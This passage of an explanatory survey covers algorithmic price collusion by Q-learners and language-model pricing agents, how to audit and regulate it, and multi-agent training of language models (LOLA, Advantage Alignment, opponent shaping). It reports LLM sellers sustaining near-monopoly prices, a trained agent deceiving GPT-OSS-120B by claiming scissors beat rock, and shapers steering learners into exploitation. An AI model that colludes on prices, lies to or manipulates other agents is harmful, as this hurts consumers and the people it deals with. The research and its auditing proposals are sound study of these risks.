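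In one example of how this can work, production is free, the highest price is 1 and all customers buy from the cheaper seller. The follower draws its prices at random, with a 0.37/p chance of exceeding any price p between 0.37 and 1. The leader then earns about p × 0.37/p = 0.37 on average at every price in that range. A slight change to the follower's distribution makes a price just under 1 the leader's best choice, and the leader learns to charge it. Each seller earns about 0.37 and customers pay about 0.74 on average, whereas competition would push the price close to zero.

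The follower's prices don't depend on anything the leader does, so they contain no threat. The leader's learning arguably acts as a threat, because if the follower always undercut the leader, the leader would learn to charge less. But the leader's learning rule is an ordinary one that nobody designed to punish, and a ban on threats would be hard to extend to it.

### How likely this is in real markets

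Training time is the most obvious difficulty. With typical settings, the learners in the original experiment needed about 850,000 periods to settle. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites a report that the average product on Amazon changed price every ten minutes in 2018. At that pace, 850,000 periods would take about 16 years. Calvano and colleagues point out that prices start to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could first train their software in simulation. Language models avoid the problem because they can set prices without this training.

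Simulated training helps Q-learners only a limited amount, because what they learn is specific to the partner they trained with. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained learners new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 percent. It recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time, but only because the learners kept adapting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that, with learning switched off, average prices fell from 67 to 13 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

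Whether prices stay high also depends on the algorithm. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) proves that mean-based learning rules reach the competitive price, or one close to it, in several standard market models. These rules, which include multiplicative weights, almost never play an action whose average payoff so far is clearly below another's. In the paper's experiments, high prices persisted only when a few sellers all used Q-learning or all used UCB, a rule that picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate of its payoff. Identical copies of UCB make the same choices at the same time, so they collect little data on what undercutting would earn. When sellers used different algorithms, prices quickly became competitive.

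This result is reassuring if sellers choose their software independently. More than 130 companies offered pricing software in 2021, so rivals don't have to use the same product, but nothing prevents them from doing so.

Cooperation also depends on limited exploration, since enough exploration removes the cooperative cycle. Conjeaud asks whether firms would choose to explore that much. In the model, each firm sets a constant exploration rate for a memoryless Q-learner, looking only at long-run profit. A firm gains by exploring more than its rival, because its algorithm learns sooner that defecting pays and exploits the rival's algorithm until that one learns the same. Firms therefore explore more than would be best for them jointly, and prices fall somewhat. But in every equilibrium, both firms earn more than the competitive profit.

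Limited field evidence suggests that the concern applies to real markets. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that margins in local two-firm markets rose by 28 percent after both firms adopted pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that margins did not rise when only one firm adopted it. This fits the explanation that the programs' interaction raises prices, since better forecasting by a single firm should have raised margins with one adopter too. But we can't tell from this pattern whether the programs punish price cuts, have coupled estimates or ignore their rivals.

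### What counts as collusion

Economists disagree about whether all of these outcomes count as collusion. Joseph Harrington's definition, which Calvano and colleagues adopt, requires a scheme that rewards firms for keeping prices high and punishes them for cutting them. Abada and colleagues reply that high prices harm consumers whatever strategy or learning rule produced them. They define algorithmic collusion as any lasting supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without being designed to.

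The law in most countries uses a narrower test than either. US courts have read the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, as requiring an express agreement between competitors. This test covers cases like the one in Britain where online poster sellers agreed on prices and used simple software to enforce the agreement on Amazon, but not independent learners that never communicate, however high their prices. Some US states have begun to regulate pricing algorithms, but mainly those that competitors share.

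Extending the law to punishment would cover few of the cases above. Memoryless learners and firms that ignore their rivals can't punish, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's audit suggests that even the original learners may not deter cheating. Calvano and colleagues defend the narrower definition by arguing that firms would soon drop software that fails to optimise, so authorities needn't worry about it. That seems optimistic, because a firm whose flawed software earns well above the competitive profit has little reason to replace it, and may earn less if it does and its rival adapts.

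A test based on price alone would cover every case, but the authority would need to know the firms' costs and demand to calculate the competitive price. The test would also penalise some firms for an unintentional statistical error.

Banning software from using competitors' prices may be a poor compromise, even though a program can't punish a price cut it can't detect. The firms that Baek and colleagues study already ignore competitors' prices, and in Wu and Zeevi's model the firms that use those prices make the market competitive. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Eschenbaum and colleagues found collusion carried over better to new partners when each learner saw only its own last price.

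### Auditing the software

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulation of its market, which nobody can do with a human manager. Besides forcing a price cut, an auditor would need to force a price rise, calculate the most profitable deviation and pair the algorithm with unfamiliar rivals. A single test of a copy that has stopped learning could still miss high prices, because prices that collapse with a new rival may rise again if the algorithm keeps learning.

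Another approach needs only market data. Chassang and Ortner, and separately Hartline and colleagues, propose a seller's swap regret as an indicator of collusion. Swap regret is how much more the seller would have earned if it had replaced one of its prices with another every time it charged that price, with its rivals' prices unchanged. For example, a seller that alternates between 1.60 and 1.80 has swap regret if it would have earned more by charging 1.70 in all the 1.80 periods. They show that if both sellers' swap regret approaches zero in a two-firm market, the average price must become competitive.

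The auditor has to apply the test to every seller. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model, the leader can have no swap regret while prices stay near the monopoly level, because the follower's fixed price distribution keeps them there. The auditor also needs a good estimate of demand, since swap regret depends on what each seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge.

Regulators or platforms could instead change what the algorithms learn from. Banchio and Mantegazza show that an auction designer can eliminate spontaneous coupling by giving bidders enough feedback to work out what they would have earned with other bids. An online marketplace could do the same for sellers by reporting how much they would have sold at other prices. But reports that also revealed rivals' otherwise hidden prices would give programs with memory the information they need to punish a price cut.

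## Pricing by language models

A seller can use a language model to set prices by describing the task in a paragraph, without the long training that Q-learners need. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) gives this as a reason why language models might plausibly be used for pricing in real markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether such sellers also reach high prices. They used the same simulated market as Calvano and colleagues, with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

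GPT-4, an OpenAI model, set each firm's price through separate calls. In each of 300 periods, the prompt gave the firm's cost, a price above which nobody would buy, and the last 100 periods of both firms' prices and the firm's own sales and profit. The model keeps no memory between calls, so each agent also wrote notes on its plans and insights, and its next prompt included them. The agents did not know the demand formula and could communicate only through their prices.

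### What a few words in the prompt change

Fish and colleagues made the user's long-run profit the top priority in every prompt. In a cautious version, they repeated this aim and warned against actions that "undermine profitability". In an undercutting version, they encouraged risky experiments and added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. They ran each version 21 times.

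Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting prompt, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, almost halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. With the cautious prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. Agents with the cautious prompt answered "yes" all 20 times when asked whether a lower price than the competitor's typically sells more, so missing information doesn't explain the difference. When the two firms used different prompts, the one with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more, which gives sellers a reason to prefer that prompt.

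The researchers repeated the cautious version in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Prices averaged 1.79, so the effect persisted after two years of progress.

In another variant, they told agents with the undercutting prompt that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. Q-learners with a low discount factor price almost competitively, but with this instruction the average price was still 1.69. The instruction is a weak test of patience because it doesn't specify how much better sooner is, and even a very patient seller prefers to be paid today. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the time horizon in the prompt more sharply, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two short-sighted agents priced at about the competitive level, and two agents with a long horizon priced about 22 percent above it.

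### Notes about price wars

The agents' notes suggest one reason for the high prices. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affect prices, Fish and colleagues reset their simulations to an early period, replaced an agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and let it choose a price again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The researchers erased the insights in both cases, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

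Fish and colleagues also measured how each firm's price followed its rival's. With the cautious prompt, when one firm's price was 0.10 lower, the other's next price was about 0.010 lower, and about half of that effect remained a period later. They consider this consistent with rewards and punishments, but the punishment is very mild. A firm that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for one period gains 0.074 in profit, and a response of the measured size would later cost it only about 0.026. A large cut might provoke a stronger reaction than the changes in ordinary play. Forcing such a cut, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learners, would show whether it does.

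### A tournament of ordinary learners

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses a market in which high prices should be harder to sustain. Two sellers offer identical goods at a cost of 0.10 per unit. The cheaper seller gets all 1,000 units of demand, and the sellers split demand equally if their prices tie. Nobody pays more than 0.36. The ordinary learners choose from 21 prices spaced 0.013 apart.

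If both sellers charge k steps above cost, each earns a margin of k steps on half the demand. A seller that undercuts by one step earns a margin of k − 1 steps on all the demand, which is more when k is above 2. The competitive prices are therefore 0, 1 and 2 steps above cost, or 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126.

Before testing language models, Bichler and colleagues paired seven standard learners in every combination, including each with itself, for ten million periods. Three (Exp3, UCB and a learner that minimises swap regret) learn only from their own profits. A fourth, PPO, is a widely used reinforcement-learning method. The other three are full-information learners, which use the rival's price to calculate what every possible price would have earned.

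Of the 28 pairings, 25 ended at competitive prices. The clearest exception, as in the earlier pricing experiments, was UCB against itself, where prices stayed at about 0.34, which is 93 percent of the way from cost to the ceiling. The other exceptions were PPO against UCB and PPO against a full-information learner. PPO reached competitive prices in its other five pairings, so maximising long-run reward, as PPO does, is not enough to produce high prices.

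Using the rival's price made learning much faster. The last column assumes one price change every ten minutes.

| Full-information learners in the market | Periods until prices became competitive | Time in a real market |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Within 10,000 | Within ten weeks |
| One | 50,000 (median) | About a year |
| None | 640,000 (median) | About 12 years |

A seller could use a slow learning algorithm for years without reaching the outcome that theory predicts for it, and a faster rival can profit in the meantime. Bichler and colleagues ran one type of language-model seller against each of four slower learning algorithms for 2,000 periods. The language-model seller earned 71 to 72 percent of the two firms' combined profit, mainly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting with high prices.

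Language models did worse against full-information learners. In one run, such a learner priced just below a language model's high prices and took 71 percent of the profit. In five runs against a different full-information learner in Fish and colleagues' market, the language model's price was only 4 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

### One model, two kinds of seller

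Bichler and colleagues then let language models compete with each other. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash in two main deployments. A deployment here means everything built around the model: its instructions, its notes, the record it receives, the form of its answer and how often it answers. One deployment, the point-price seller, closely follows the design of Fish and colleagues. The other, the distribution seller, is cheaper to run because it calls the model less often.

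| | Point-price seller | Distribution seller |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | One price | A probability for each of 21 prices |
| Frequency | Every period | Every 25 periods |
| Record of the past | Each of the last 100 periods | Summary for each price over 75 periods |
| Rival's price | Visible | Hidden |
| Instruction | Put long-run profit first | Choose prices that perform well |
| Average market price against itself | 0.322 | 0.113 |

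Two point-price sellers took 85 percent of the gains from trade and left customers 15 percent. Two distribution sellers left customers 95 percent.

The second result is partly due to selection. Bichler and colleagues chose this distribution seller from ten candidates because it had low regret and stayed close to equilibrium when playing against itself. But after removing the poorest learners, they also selected a candidate for high profits and prices and gave it the profit-first instruction. That candidate answered every 50 periods and also ended at 0.113 against itself.

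They returned to Fish and colleagues' market and changed the point-price seller step by step to find out which difference mattered. The table gives average prices over five runs of each version, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Version | Price level |
|---|---|
| Original point-price seller | 0.97 |
| Answers with a distribution | 1.07 |
| Rival's price hidden | 0.56 |
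| Past summarised | 0.53 |
| Past summarised and rival's price hidden | 0.31 |
| The same, answering with a distribution | 0.24 |
| The same, answering every 50 periods | 0.14 |

Prices fell when the model received different information, but changing only the form of its answer made little difference. Shortening the record to five periods did not lower prices, so the summary's effect doesn't come from giving the model less history. The direction of these effects is better established than their size because results vary a lot between runs, especially with the rival's price hidden, where they range from about 0.25 to 0.93.

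The agents' notes changed in the same way. In the original market, 98 percent of notes contained phrases about the rival, such as how it would respond or how to avoid a price war. With summaries and hidden prices, 3 to 6 percent did, and most notes discussed which of the seller's own prices had worked. These counts come from keyword matches, and an agent that never sees its rival's price has less to write about the rival.

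### The deployment as part of the learning rule

An analyst can write down the update rule for multiplicative weights and study it before any agent plays. A language model's parameters stay fixed in these experiments, and it adapts only because each prompt contains new text. The state of the dynamical system is the record of past periods and the notes, and the learning rule is whatever the model does with that text. Replacing raw records with summaries changes both the state and the rule, even though the model and the market stay the same.

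An agent's notes also affect how it learns, so they are more than a minor detail of the software. When Fish and colleagues had a single GPT-4 agent set prices as a monopolist, it found the best price in all 12 runs. When they erased its notes between periods, it did so in only 6.

Nobody has a compact formula for how a language model's next price depends on several pages of text, so researchers can't use the calculation that worked for the two-road game, where one slope determined whether learning would settle. They can instead run the whole system and describe what happens, or fit a simpler rule to its behaviour.

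### A high price and a seller just below it

Real competitors are unlikely to choose identical deployments. Bichler and colleagues paired a point-price seller with a distribution seller that answered every period. When each could see the other's price, their prices reached the top of the range after about 45 periods. Over the last 100 periods, the point-price seller always charged the maximum of 0.36. The distribution seller charged the same price two thirds of the time and one step less otherwise, taking every customer when it charged less. It earned 66 percent of their combined profit, which was 98 percent of what a monopolist would earn.

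When the distribution seller could not see its rival's price, it still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. It followed the point-price seller's price upwards and usually stayed below it. The point-price seller occasionally cut its price to win customers back, then returned to the top. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern anchor-and-harvest: one seller maintains or repeatedly restores a high price, while another charges less and makes most of the sales. The average price was 0.26, and the distribution seller took 71 percent of the profit. Hiding rivals' prices lowered prices when both sellers used the same deployment, but here prices remained far above the competitive level.

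The point-price seller in the first of these runs could have nearly tripled its profit in the next period by charging just under 0.347. Whether this would have raised its long-run profit depends on how its rival would have reacted, which Bichler and colleagues did not test. They therefore describe these patterns as price regimes and do not claim that they are equilibria. An audit like the one Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran on Q-learners should be possible here, because researchers can restart a language-model market from any period and change one seller's price.

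Each of these mixed markets was run only once, so the results show what can happen but not how often. Keppo and colleagues found that differences between sellers usually lowered prices. The markup fell from 22 percent to 10 percent when one agent was short-sighted, and to 7 percent when one had less data. Against Q-learners it was between 2 and 8 percent. When a large model was paired with a smaller one, the markup was 21 percent, and the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

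### A simple rule that imitates the distribution seller

A surrogate model is a simple explicit rule fitted to imitate an agent whose real update rule is unknown. Bichler and colleagues built one for the distribution seller that answers every 25 periods, starting from patterns in its notes. The surrogate gives each price a score:

score = remembered profit − 0.018 × remembered failures − 0.096 × steps above the current price.

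The rule measures remembered profit as a share of monopoly profit and gives the latest result at a price a weight of 82 percent. It counts periods without a sale as failures, and it takes the price the seller used most often in the last block of periods as the current price. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the rule moves some probability to the four prices just above the current one. It then mixes the result with the seller's recent prices, which receive a weight of 55 to 60 percent.

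This seller's prices drift down because the score penalises a step up by more than it rewards the extra profit. If two neighbouring prices both win every customer, the higher one earns an extra 5 percent of monopoly profit, which adds 0.05 to the score, but the penalty for being a step higher is 0.096. Upward moves therefore depend on the small amount of deliberate probing. About 90 percent of the seller's notes mention failed prices or lost sales, but the separate penalty for failures is close to zero because a failed sale already lowers the remembered profit.

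Over all cases, the surrogate predicts the next answer only as well as a forecast of "no change", which is hard to beat because the seller's average price moved by less than one step in 78 percent of cases. When the price did move, the surrogate was modestly better, with an average error of 10.7 percent of the price range, compared with 12.1 percent for "no change".

The surrogate did better when Bichler and colleagues put it in the language model's place in 70 simulated markets and let it play to the end. Its final average price differed from the language model's by 0.020 on average, about one and a half price steps. The other simple rules they tried were off by 0.033 to 0.074. The surrogate also reproduced competitive pricing between two distribution sellers and undercutting against slow learners.

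These tests used new random seeds, but every type of opponent also appeared in the data used for fitting, so they don't show that the surrogate would predict prices against a new type of opponent. The surrogate also doesn't describe the point-price seller, whose high prices seem to depend on expectations about the rival. Bichler and colleagues did not fit the surrogate in Fish and colleagues' market.

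An explicit rule also allows proofs. Bichler and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the rule reaches competitive prices when it plays against itself. But the proof assumes perfect knowledge of payoffs and leaves out the penalty for higher prices, which largely determines how the fitted rule behaves. The evidence about the rule that imitates the language model still comes from simulation.

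### Fitting trust

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) fitted a different kind of rule. In their main example, two agents using Google's Gemini Pro choose quantities, and each unit earns 15 minus the total quantity. At the Nash equilibrium, each chooses 5 and earns 25. If both choose 3.75 instead, each earns about 28.

They assume that an agent maximises its own profit plus θ times the other's profit, minus a penalty for differing from the other's quantity. The weight θ measures trust or cooperation, and a second parameter, γ, sets the size of the penalty. With γ at zero, agent 1's choice x₁ against x₂ implies

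θ = (15 − 2x₁ − x₂)/x₂.

Both agents began at a price of 5, which gives θ = 0. Agent 1 then dropped to 4 while agent 2 stayed at 5, so agent 1's θ was 0.40. Agent 1 next chose 3.75, for which the fitted θ is 0.50 while agent 2 is still at 5 and 0.875 once agent 2 moves to 4. By the fifth round both agents chose 3.75 and θ was 1, meaning that each gave the other's profit the same weight as its own.

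When Yao and colleagues made the other agent raise its quantity to 5.625, agent 1 responded with 5. They interpret this as θ falling to 0 and γ rising to 1. But one quantity can't determine two parameters, and θ = 0.1 with γ = 1.9 fits equally well. In the next round, the other agent dropped to 2.5 and agent 1 returned to 3.75. The researchers report θ = 1 and γ = 0, but these values don't satisfy their equation, which gives θ = 2 if γ is 0.

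They also propose formulas for how the parameters change, based on the agents' stated reasoning. In these formulas, θ falls when the other agent takes more than its cooperative share and as the last round approaches. The approaching end did matter in the experiment, where an agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round nine and played its best reply in the last round. But in a ten-round game the formula caps θ at 0.6 in round five, when the fitted value was already 1. The trust parameter θ is therefore a useful summary of what the agents did, but the formulas don't yet reproduce how it changed over the game.

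### Whether a fitted rule would survive a new model or prompt

Yao and colleagues warn that their results depend on the prompt, the context and the model. When they told agents to consider only the current round, play went to the Nash equilibrium, which corresponds to θ = 0 throughout. Their cooperative prompt for a related bidding game tells the agent to signal with low bids, match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one. If the quantity game used similar instructions, the fitted trust partly measures how well the model follows them. Agents that saw only the total quantity behaved erratically, even though they need only the total to calculate their own profit.

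Some broad findings hold across models. Fish and colleagues' cautious prompt led to high prices with both GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Keppo and colleagues confirmed their main results with GPT-5-mini. Details such as how sellers split the profit are less consistent. Bichler and colleagues paired a point-price seller with one that received summaries, and both could see the other's price. With Gemini 3 Flash, the seller with summaries took 86 percent of the profit. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the point-price seller took 96 percent when reasoning was switched on, and the two split the profit equally when it was off. Prices stayed well above the competitive level in all three runs.

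The effects of market structure may be more robust than fitted parameters. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) simulated auctions with several classes of bidding algorithm. More bidders raised revenue in every experiment, while the better auction format depended on the class of algorithm. For language models, however, even the number of competitors is an uncertain predictor of prices. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, the markup was 36 percent with three sellers and 3 percent with five, but Bichler and colleagues' single run with four point-price sellers ended at the price ceiling.

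Analysts should therefore treat a new prompt or model as a new learner until tests show otherwise. The same caution applies to models of opinion change fitted to groups of language models. A useful test would fit the surrogate to some prompts, models and opponents, then use it to predict prices for a combination not used in the fitting. The form of the rule would still be useful if only its parameters needed refitting, but if the form also failed, as the distribution seller's rule does for the point-price seller, the analyst would need a new rule.

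## Language models trained against each other

The pricing agents in the previous section adapted without any change to their parameters. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which changes their parameters. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested how cooperation changes when models train by playing each other.

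### Three games and a drift towards greed

Each of their games has two players and ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. The researchers called the actions A and B and never named the game, so that a model couldn't recall the textbook answer.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 per piece to a player, and the players value at least one type differently. They simultaneously state how many pieces they want. If their requests exceed the supply, each gets a share in proportion to its request, so asking for more never hurts a player in the current round. Over the whole game, both earn more if each leaves the other the items the other values more.

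Trust-and-Split has only ten coins, but their values are private. Each player draws rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message before asking for coins. Both players see both hands afterwards, so they can detect a lie before the next round.

The researchers trained four small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played against itself, and the training method reinforced choices from games in which the agent earned more than average. The last column of the table gives average rewards per round over three runs of Qwen 2.5. In these runs, the agent also played older copies of itself.

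| | Both greedy | Both fully cooperative | After independent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 127.5 | 83.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 50 | 29.0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, every model began above the greedy level and gradually fell to it. The other two games give less support to the idea that training destroys existing cooperation. In those games, the Qwen models rose above the greedy level for a while and then collapsed, but the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, the trained agents asked for everything, including items they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

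Knowing which round is last would by itself give a model a reason to defect, but Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained with games of random length.

### Two ways to compute an update

The drift occurs because each agent's update treats the other agent as fixed. The two agents' expected rewards, V₁ and V₂, each depend on both agents' parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. If agent 1 learns independently, it changes θ₁ in the direction ∂V₁/∂θ₁, which measures how V₁ changes with θ₁ when θ₂ stays the same.

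A simplified prisoner's dilemma with one parameter per agent shows the problem. Suppose agent 1 returns each cooperative move with probability k and answers every defection with defection. Agent 2 cooperates with probability y in every round. Over a long game with the payoffs above, their average rewards per round are

V₁ = 1 + 4y − ky − ky² and V₂ = 1 − y + 4ky − ky².

At k = y = 0.5, the slope of V₁ in k is −y − y² = −0.75. Returning favours lowers agent 1's payoff for now, so an independent learner lowers k. Agent 2 still gains from cooperating at this point, because the slope of V₂ in y is 4k − 1 − 2ky = 0.5. Once k falls far enough (to one third, if y is still 0.5), agent 2 no longer gains from cooperating either, and both agents end up defecting.

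Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed an update that takes the other agent's learning into account. Their method, known as LOLA, maximises the reward agent 1 will get after agent 2 has taken its next learning step. If agent 2 is an independent learner with learning rate η, that step is η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂. For a small step, agent 1's reward afterwards is approximately

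V₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂V₂/∂θ₂).

Differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives the ordinary slope plus two further terms, one for each factor in the product. LOLA keeps

η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first factor after η is how much agent 1 gains when agent 2 changes, and the second is how much agent 1 can alter the direction in which agent 2 learns. Foerster and colleagues drop the other term, in which agent 1 treats agent 2's next step as fixed and only prepares for it.

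In the example, ∂V₁/∂y = 4 − k − 2ky = 3 and ∂²V₂/∂k∂y = 4 − 2y = 3, so the extra term is 9η. If η is above 1/12, it outweighs the −0.75 and agent 1 becomes more willing to return favours, because doing so teaches agent 2 to cooperate.

The term favours cooperation here only because agent 1 can respond to what agent 2 did. In a single round of the same game, cooperating more gives the other agent a stronger incentive to defect, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. The second factor is then −1, and LOLA learners learn to defect even faster than independent ones.

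Foerster and colleagues did 50 training runs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with pairs of agents that remembered the last round. Independent learners ended up defecting against each other, while LOLA learners mostly played tit-for-tat. In repeated matching pennies, LOLA learners converged to the Nash equilibrium.

LOLA needs the other agent's parameters, or an estimate of them from its behaviour. It also assumes that the other agent is an independent learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this arrogance, because each agent's update assumes that it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. The computation needed for each update also grows with the square of the number of parameters, according to Piche and colleagues, which makes LOLA impractical for language models.

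### A cheaper way to teach reciprocity

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) avoids the second derivative. It assumes that agent 2 chooses by softmax, so that agent 2 takes an action more often when the action's long-run value to it rises. Agent 1 can then influence agent 2 by changing what agent 2's actions are worth. If agent 2 helps agent 1, and agent 1 then does something good for agent 2, the helpful action becomes more valuable to agent 2, which will repeat it more often.

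An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than the agent's average result from the same situation. Advantage Alignment trains agent 1 as if its action in round t had earned

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …],

where A₁ and A₂ are the two agents' advantages, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. With β at zero, this is independent training again.

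Suppose β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma. Agent 1 considers a move whose advantage is −0.5 for itself and 1 for agent 2. If agent 1's advantages were 1 in the last round and 2 in the round before, the bracket is 2.52 and the move scores −0.5 + 0.45 × 2.52 = 0.63, so training reinforces it. If those earlier advantages were −1 and −2, the same move scores −1.63 and training discourages it. Agent 1 therefore learns to be generous only after good treatment.

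Duque and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition on the gradients, LOLA's extra term is also a sum of products of the two agents' advantages. Averaged over ten runs, the policy their agents learned in the repeated prisoner's dilemma was close to tit-for-tat.

Piche and colleagues adapted the method to language models and used it to train Qwen 2.5 eight times on each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents earned 2.96 of a possible 3 when they played against themselves. In Split No-Comm they earned 109.8, or 86 percent of the maximum. For Trust-and-Split, the researchers also produced greedy agents through independent training, and unconditional cooperators by giving each agent the sum of both agents' rewards.

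| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | First agent earns | Second agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator with cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Pairs of agents trained for the joint reward do best, but a greedy partner takes most of the gains when matched with one of them. Advantage Alignment agents lose only a little to greedy partners. They take somewhat more than an equal share from unconditional cooperators, so they are not purely reciprocal.

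In each of the two splitting games, the average includes two runs out of eight that ended at the greedy level. The other six must therefore have averaged about 119 in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split, which is close to full cooperation. Piche and colleagues attribute the failed runs to numerical mismatches during training that eventually garbled the models' output. The method may also make recovery hard, because Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, so the term does not push a run away once it has settled there.

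If β is too large, an agent can raise its score by doing badly itself, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. When Piche and colleagues tried the Qwen settings on another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed text. The evidence that Advantage Alignment works for language models therefore comes from one model family.

Advantage Alignment also needs the other agent's advantages, and therefore its rewards, during training. A developer has these when the model plays itself or another agent in a simulation. A company training against a rival's agent in a live market would usually have to guess them. Once trained, the agent needs only the information an ordinary player sees. For larger groups, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) adds one product of advantages for every other agent, so the trainer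 needs everyone's rewards.

Reciprocity isn't always good for outsiders, since the same training could presumably teach pricing agents to collude.

### Training an agent to find a weakness

Piche and colleagues also searched for a profitable strategy against a fixed opponent, much as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did when auditing Q-learners. They froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new agent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. In eight runs of Trust-and-Split, the new agent failed to exploit the frozen one and learned to cooperate with it. This is good evidence that the frozen agent is robust, though the training could have missed a weakness.

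GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, did worse in the same test. The learner began to exploit it after about 50 training steps, and over three runs the learner's reward kept rising while GPT-OSS-120B's fell. Among other tricks, the learner claimed that scissors beat rock, so that it appeared to hold the winning hand, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. The researchers had set GPT-OSS-120B to a low reasoning effort, and it reasoned about arithmetic instead of whether the other player was lying. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave a similar result.

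The exploited model in these tests wasn't learning. When the other agent does learn, an agent may also be able to exploit it by influencing what it learns. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) demonstrated this in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* with two copies of a Gemma 2 model with about 2 billion parameters. One copy was an ordinary learner that updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five such games and maximised its total reward over all five. Its prompt included running counts of past outcomes, so it could track how the learner's behaviour was changing. The shaper could therefore learn to give up some reward early to get more once the learner had changed.

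| | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The results with a shaper are averages over five runs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing. The learner ended up cooperating with an agent that nearly always defected. It would have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so learning left it worse off than it ends up against another ordinary learner. It probably failed to recover because by then it hardly ever tried defecting.

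In the stag hunt, the same method helped both agents. Ordinary learners settled on hunting hare in 90 percent of runs, but with a shaper, both agents ended up hunting stag in every run. The shaper was still self-interested, but its best outcome was also its opponent's best. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that it preferred mutual cooperation to any other outcome, and both agents then learned to cooperate. An ordinary learner's outcome can therefore depend on the objective somebody else gave the shaper.

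The agents in this experiment answered with a single word and couldn't exchange messages. Larger models that can talk to each other might be harder to exploit, or better at exploiting others. The danger is greatest for models that keep training on their own interactions, because a shaper needs no access to them beyond playing against them.

### Cooperation from not knowing the opponent

LOLA and the shaper both influence how another agent's parameters change. A model can also adapt within a single game by using what it has seen so far, which gives other agents another way to influence it. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that such adaptation can lead to cooperation without any shaping term in the update.

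The agents were small sequence models, which predict what comes next but are not language models, trained on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies, each with its own probabilities of cooperating after each outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agents whom they were facing. The learners came to cooperate with each other under two different training algorithms.

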